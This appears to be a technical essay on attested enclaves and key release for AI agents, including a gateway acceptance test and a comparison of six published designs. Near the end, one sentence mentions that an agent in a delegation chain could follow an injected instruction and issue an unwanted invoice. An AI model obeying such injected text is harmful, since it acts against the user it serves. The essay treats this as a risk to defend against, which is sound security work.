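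Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets the user's device check the server's software before sending a prompt, according to Xie and colleagues. Apple publishes the compiled programs and records them in a transparency log, so researchers can inspect what the servers are supposed to run. Xie and colleagues contrast this with two smaller services, Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems' Privatemode, whose images outsiders can rebuild from source. Inspecting a compiled program takes much more work than reading its source code, but it does not depend on the source matching the program.

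Anthropic's work is at an earlier stage. Its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes a design and its risks, but not a service that customers can attest. Anthropic staff took part in the 2024 pilot, but the enclave held GPT-2 and none of the company's own models.

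## Testing whether a design has been demonstrated

Many papers on enclaves for AI describe unfinished systems, often in the same present tense that other papers use to report tests. For example, "the key service releases the key only to attested code" can describe a plan, a simulation on a laptop, or a service that has for years rejected code that fails attestation. To tell which, a reviewer has to find out what ran, on which hardware, and which requests it refused.

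### Stages of evidence

The ordering below is original to this comparison and doesn't come from any standard.

1. Described: the designers explain the system in text, diagrams or pseudocode. Readers can look for errors in the logic, but nothing has run.
2. Simulated: the software runs with an emulated security chip or invented attestation evidence. This tests the messages and checks, but not the isolation, because an emulator keeps its signing key in ordinary memory.
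3. Attested on real hardware: a genuine TEE starts the image, and a verifier traces the signature to its root and compares the measurements.
4. Key release tested: a key service gives the secret to approved code and refuses it to other code.
5. Run end to end: the model or agent does its real work in the protected environment with the released secret.
6. Checked by outsiders: people with no stake in the result repeat the tests or examine the running system.

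Projects don't always go through the stages in this order. The Llama 3.1 benchmarks, for example, ran a real model in a Nitro enclave without a key service. It is therefore better to record a stage for each part of a system than to give the whole system one grade, and to judge any claim about the whole by the least-tested part it depends on.

A reviewer can start by restating the claim as a sentence that a test could disprove and that names the secret, the approved code and the adversary. For the gateway, this might be "an intruder on the parent instance cannot get the bakery's data key from KMS without running the reviewed gateway". The reviewer should then read the experimental set-up and the limitations before the abstract, and write down the processor and GPU models, the program that ran, and every check that the researchers skipped or replaced with a stand-in.

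The reviewer should then check that, in a single run, the same program produced the attestation, received the key and did the AI work. Three separate experiments can each succeed without showing that these steps work together. Finally, the reviewer should look for a failed attack by each adversary named in the claim.

### An acceptance test for the gateway

The table assumes the key policy described earlier, which requires PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 and doesn't let the administrator decrypt anything. The tester stores a dummy token under the real master key M, so a failed test exposes nothing valuable.

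| Case | What the tester does | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved image | Starts the reviewed gateway and asks it to open the dummy token | KMS returns the data key, encrypted to the gateway's public key, and the gateway opens the token | Log entry with the approved PCR0 |
| One changed byte | Changes one letter of a log message in the code, then rebuilds and starts the gateway | PCR0 and PCR2 change, and KMS refuses | Both sets of measurements; the error |
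| Debug mode | Starts the approved image with `--debug-mode` | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 are zeros, and KMS refuses | The attestation document; the error |
| Request without attestation | Calls Decrypt from the parent, using the parent's role but no document | KMS refuses | The error; a log entry with no attestation fields |
| Administrator calls Decrypt directly | Uses the key administrator's role | KMS refuses | The error; a log entry naming that role |
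| Expired document | Saves a valid attestation document and sends it again after more than five minutes | KMS refuses | The document's timestamp, the time of the request and the error |
| Withdrawn version | Removes an old version's measurements from the policy, waits for the change to spread and starts that version | KMS refuses the old version and still serves the new one | The policy before and after; both log entries |

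A refusal counts only if the same request succeeds once the tester removes the fault. A network failure or a misspelt encryption context also makes Decrypt fail, so a gateway that couldn't reach KMS would appear to pass six of the seven tests. To test the expired document, the tester can send it after one minute and again after six. KMS should answer the first request, with a reply only the gateway can read, and refuse the second. The withdrawn version should also have received the key before the policy changed.

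The debug test is worth running even though it uses an approved image. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* explains that debug mode sets every register to zero except PCR3 and PCR4, which describe the parent instance. A policy that checked only PCR3 would therefore release the key to a debug enclave. The changed-byte test would also expose this mistake.

An outsider who can't run these tests should ask for the measurements with build instructions, the full text of the key policy, the refusal errors and the CloudTrail records. The policy text has to include any IAM policies and grants that apply to M, since these can open a second route to the key. For a request from an enclave, AWS's documentation shows that the log contains these fields:

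```
"additionalEventData": {
  "recipient": {
    "attestationDocumentModuleId": "enclave_id",
    "attestationDocumentEnclaveImageDigest": "PCR0"
  }
}
```

The first field identifies the enclave and, as Prowler notes, contains the parent instance's ID, so a reviewer can trace a request to one machine. The second should match the published PCR0. AWS leaves the ciphertext and the decrypted data out of these entries, so the company can show them to a customer without exposing tokens. AWS also publishes sample entries for failed Decrypt calls, so the company should have records of refused requests too.

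The company chooses which log entries to hand over, and it could have run the tests on a copy of the system with a stricter policy. A reviewer can make this harder by watching the tests live and choosing the word to change in the log message. A customer who keeps M in their own AWS account can read the log there.

### What six published designs actually ran

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts from a weakness in the records that AI agents keep of their own actions. A signed record can show what an agent did and who authorised it, but the software that writes the record may itself be compromised. Sokolov proposes tying each record to a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module. In simplified form, with a for the module's attestation key, the module produces

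Sign(a, register values ‖ H(outcome) ‖ nonce)

so nobody can change the recorded outcome without invalidating the signature.

Sokolov tested this on one workstation with swtpm, a software emulator of such a module. The checking program accepted a good record and detected a changed model measurement, a replayed statement and a forged outcome. Three of the four cases were attacks or faults, a better balance than in many larger projects. But the "model measurement" was an invented value, not the hash of a model, the agent's record was synthetic, and the checking program did not verify a manufacturer's endorsement. Sokolov writes that the proposal is limited to architecture and design, and calls the experiment "a feasibility demonstration on emulated hardware, not a hardware-rooted guarantee". The proposal reached the simulated stage and does not include key release.

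*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adapts passkeys, the device-held keys that replace passwords, for AI agents. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests only within limits that a named person has approved. In the cloud, a key service would release the keys only to an environment with the expected measurement.

Ganesan has not fully implemented the design and reports no measurements. Ganesan instead applies it to five real incidents and expects it would have blocked three and contained two. In one, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and the design would have left no credentials on disk to collect. Ganesan describes these outcomes as qualitative judgements. They are a good reason to build the system, but the design remains at the first stage.

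Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe a confidential version of Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers across many machines. Its key broker releases a secret only if three conditions hold:

- the virtual machine has an approved measurement and recent enough firmware
- the container's hash is on a signed list
- the policy for that particular secret names this combination of machine and container.

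In the recommended mode, the broker forwards the request to a service run by the customer, which checks the attestation again and encrypts the secret to the container's attested public key, so the broker can't read it. In the fallback mode, the customer's key service can't encrypt to such a key, so the secret passes through the broker's protected memory in readable form. An attacker who had broken into the broker could read it there.

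The C8s design is detailed, and Asad and colleagues write that two of its methods for approving container images are in use for a small number of workloads. But the paper has no evaluation section and reports no case in which a key was released or refused. A customer considering C8s should ask for the acceptance test above, with one extra case for each of the three conditions.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) split a key among several services so that no single service can decrypt users' data. An operator runs a language model and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, other machines decrypt the record inside TEEs, rerun the model and compare the results byte by byte.

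The private key k for these records is split into n shares, of which any t are enough to rebuild it. Alves and colleagues suggest Shamir's secret sharing, which hides k in a polynomial with random coefficients:

f(x) = k + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₍t−1₎x^(t−1)

Service i holds the share f(i). Any t shares determine the polynomial and therefore k = f(0), while fewer than t reveal nothing about k. Each service would check an enclave's attestation before sending its share.

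The experiments tested a different part of the system. For a byte-by-byte comparison to work, the same model and prompt must always give exactly the same output, which GPUs do not normally guarantee. Over 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100s, every output matched, and making the outputs repeatable slowed the model by only about 1.8%. Outputs from an H100 never matched those from an older A100. This result is useful, but the experiments did not include an attested enclave, and no share was released or refused. Alves and colleagues also say they evaluated the overhead of verification, but they report no figures for it.

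A test of the key split would also need to cover the enclave that rebuilds the key k. The enclave holds all of k in memory, so an attacker who breaks into it or forges its attestation can decrypt every record encrypted under k. Splitting the key protects against a dishonest key service but not against this attack. The paper also lists the operator as never seeing readable data, even though the operator runs the model on the request. Keeping that data unreadable to the operator would require a TEE on the operator's machine, but the design makes attestation from the operator optional.

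*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) went further with real hardware. In Kubernetes, an administrator may be able to open a command line inside a confidential VM. EnclaveX addresses this by attesting the individual AI program as well as the VM, giving secrets only to that program and disabling memory dumps.

The researchers ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H200 in confidential mode. EnclaveX added no measurable delay beyond that of an ordinary confidential VM. The confidential VM and GPU together increased the time between tokens by 35 to 74%, and the increase was smaller at larger batch sizes. Forough and colleagues cite throughput losses of only 4 to 8% in tests on the H100.

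The attestation test was separate and left out several steps:

- The machine was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, so the researchers skipped Intel's check of the signed report.
- They skipped the GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise.
- They supplied the key for signing the program's attestation by hand, although the design releases it only after the VM passes attestation.
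- The program they attested did nothing except exit.

Schambach and colleagues showed that a language model can run in this environment and that their program-level check is fast. They did not show an attested language model receiving a key, or an administrator trying and failing to read a key, so their statement that the validation included "full attestation chain verification" goes beyond what they ran.

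In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let several pods share one confidential VM while each has its own attestation. A pod is a small group of containers that Kubernetes manages together. A measured program called the agent (not an AI agent) identifies the pod requesting evidence and puts a hash of the pod's identity and configuration into the report that the hardware signs.

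This project reports the most convincing refusals on real hardware of the six. The researchers used Intel's tools to verify the signed reports of three pods. When a pod claimed another pod's identity, the agent ignored the claim and reported the pod's true identity. After the machine switched permanently to its secure mode, it refused a pod that requested access to the host's network. Producing the evidence took about 24 milliseconds.

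The performance tests used idle pods, and the project did not run an AI model or use a confidential GPU. The design's key service checks a pod's identity before returning keys, but Yang and colleagues report no test in which it refused to return them. They also describe the servers as Ice Lake, an Intel generation that appears to predate TDX. The processor may be misnamed, since an attestation report that passes Intel's check has to come from a TDX machine, but the discrepancy is a good reason to ask for the attestation reports.

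| Design | Attestation | Key release and refusal | AI workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov's agent evidence | Simulated | Not part of the proposal | None; synthetic record |
| Agent Authenticator | Described | Described | None |
| C8s key broker | Described; some image checks in use | Described | No test reported |
| EigenAI key split | Described | Described | Ran on H100s, with no TEE reported |
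| EnclaveX | Real hardware, without Intel's check | Described; researchers supplied the signing key by hand | Ran on TDX with one H200 |
| Pod attestation on dstack | Real hardware | Described; only other kinds of refusal tested | None; idle pods |

None of the six papers reports that outsiders repeated its tests.

### What these projects usually leave out

None of the six projects shows a key service refusing to release a key to the wrong code, although that refusal is the main reason to combine attestation with key release. This is the most common gap and the easiest to fill. Researchers who already have a working key release need only change one byte of the code and run it again. They may omit this test because a demonstration is meant to show a system working.

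Forough and colleagues found wider gaps in their survey of confidential computing for AI agents. They conclude that several hardware parts are mature enough for targeted use, but that no widely established framework combines them into a complete system for agents. They compared seven published systems against nine security goals, such as keeping the model secret and protecting calls to tools. Omega, an agent platform built on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100, directly addresses five of the goals, more than any other system. None of the seven directly addresses freshness (protection against the reuse of old evidence and messages) or side channels.

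Even these counts overstate the evidence that a system works, because Forough and colleagues count a goal as covered if a paper provides a mechanism that directly addresses it, whether or not anyone has tried to defeat the mechanism.

Most of the protection covers a single call to a model, but an agent also uses tools and keeps a memory. Only Omega and AttestMCP, an extension to a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, directly protect tool calls. Long-term memory is even less protected. Agents often keep it in a vector store, a database that finds text by meaning, and Forough and colleagues write that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects these stores. If the bakery's agent looked up supplier details in such a store, whoever ran the database could read them or change a bank account number, even if the model and the gateway ran in perfect enclaves. A reviewer should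 therefore list every place an agent reads from or writes to, and mark which ones are inside an attested environment.

None of the six projects tested moving data between confidential GPUs, which is necessary when a model is too large for one GPU. At one byte per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters needs 405 GB for its weights. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights need at least three GPUs. EnclaveX used one GPU and a model about a fiftieth of that size. Forough and colleagues add that most benchmarks have used models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and that nobody has characterised what happens when many agents share confidential GPUs.

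### Attestation across a chain of agents

Suppose the bakery gives a job to a planning agent, which passes the invoicing to a billing agent, which calls the gateway. Each may run in a different company's TEE. The bakery verifies the planner, the planner verifies the billing agent, and the billing agent verifies the gateway. The bakery can rely on the gateway through this chain only if it knows what the two agents in between would accept.

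One possible solution is for each program's image to contain the approved measurement of the next. In simplified form, with m₃ for the gateway's measurement,

m₂ = H(billing agent's code ‖ m₃)

m₁ = H(planner's code ‖ m₂)

The bakery then has to check only m₁. But a one-line fix to the gateway changes m₃, and therefore m₂ and m₁, so all three companies have to release new images. Keeping the approved values outside the images makes updates easier, but the bakery can then no longer tell from m₁ which billing agents the planner accepts. If the gateway also has to approve the billing agent, each image would need to contain the other's hash. Imamura's two enclaves avoided this circular dependency by rebuilding each other's images.

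The bakery could instead ask for all three attestation documents and check them itself. It would also need proof that the three machines worked on the same job, and it would have to reject the whole chain if any document was too old. Forough and colleagues write that no current TEE supports this kind of combined trust by itself, and that nobody has proposed a complete method that also handles revocation and the limits of each agent's authority.

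Ganesan's design addresses those limits. A person signs a mandate, which lists the services and actions an agent may use, an expiry time and a minimum level of hardware protection. An agent can pass on a narrower mandate, but never a wider one:

services(child) ⊆ services(parent)

actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

protection(child) ≥ protection(parent)

Every agent in the chain also needs an attested key. If the planner may read and issue invoices until Friday, it can let the billing agent issue invoices until Wednesday, but it can't let the billing agent change the bakery's bank details. Ganesan plans to prove formally that authority can only narrow in this way.

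Even with such a proof, the billing agent could misread the planner's message, or follow an injected instruction, and issue an invoice that the mandate allows but the bakery never wanted. Forough and colleagues point out that attestation can show which code ran at each step of any chain, but not that the user's original intention was preserved.

### What a design paper can claim

A design paper is useful before anyone builds the system. Protocol errors are easier to fix on paper, and researchers found relay attacks on attested TLS by formally analyzing models of the protocols. Ganesan wants the design to serve as a starting point for a standard, which needs public discussion before companies commit to code. Publishing only finished systems would delay that discussion until changes were hard to make.

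This is a good argument for publishing designs, but not for describing them as if they already worked. A reader deciding where to put a credential needs to know which statements are plans. Sokolov's sentence about emulated hardware is a good model because it states both the result and its limit.

The other papers could often do the same with small changes. Asad and colleagues write that C8s provides guarantees "cryptographically provable to any independent third party verifier". Until they publish a test, they could accurately say that they designed C8s so that a third party could verify these properties. Schambach and colleagues could write that they measured a language model on TDX and an H200, and separately timed the attestation of a minimal program without Intel's signature check. Yang and colleagues call their evidence a hardware-backed proof of a pod's identity, but the hardware signs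 a statement about the pod that a measured program generates, so the proof also depends on that program being correct.

The gateway company should describe its own tests just as precisely. If it had run and passed all seven itself, it could write, "KMS released our test key to the image with PCR0 fac540c3… and refused the six requests listed below. Nobody outside the company has repeated these tests."
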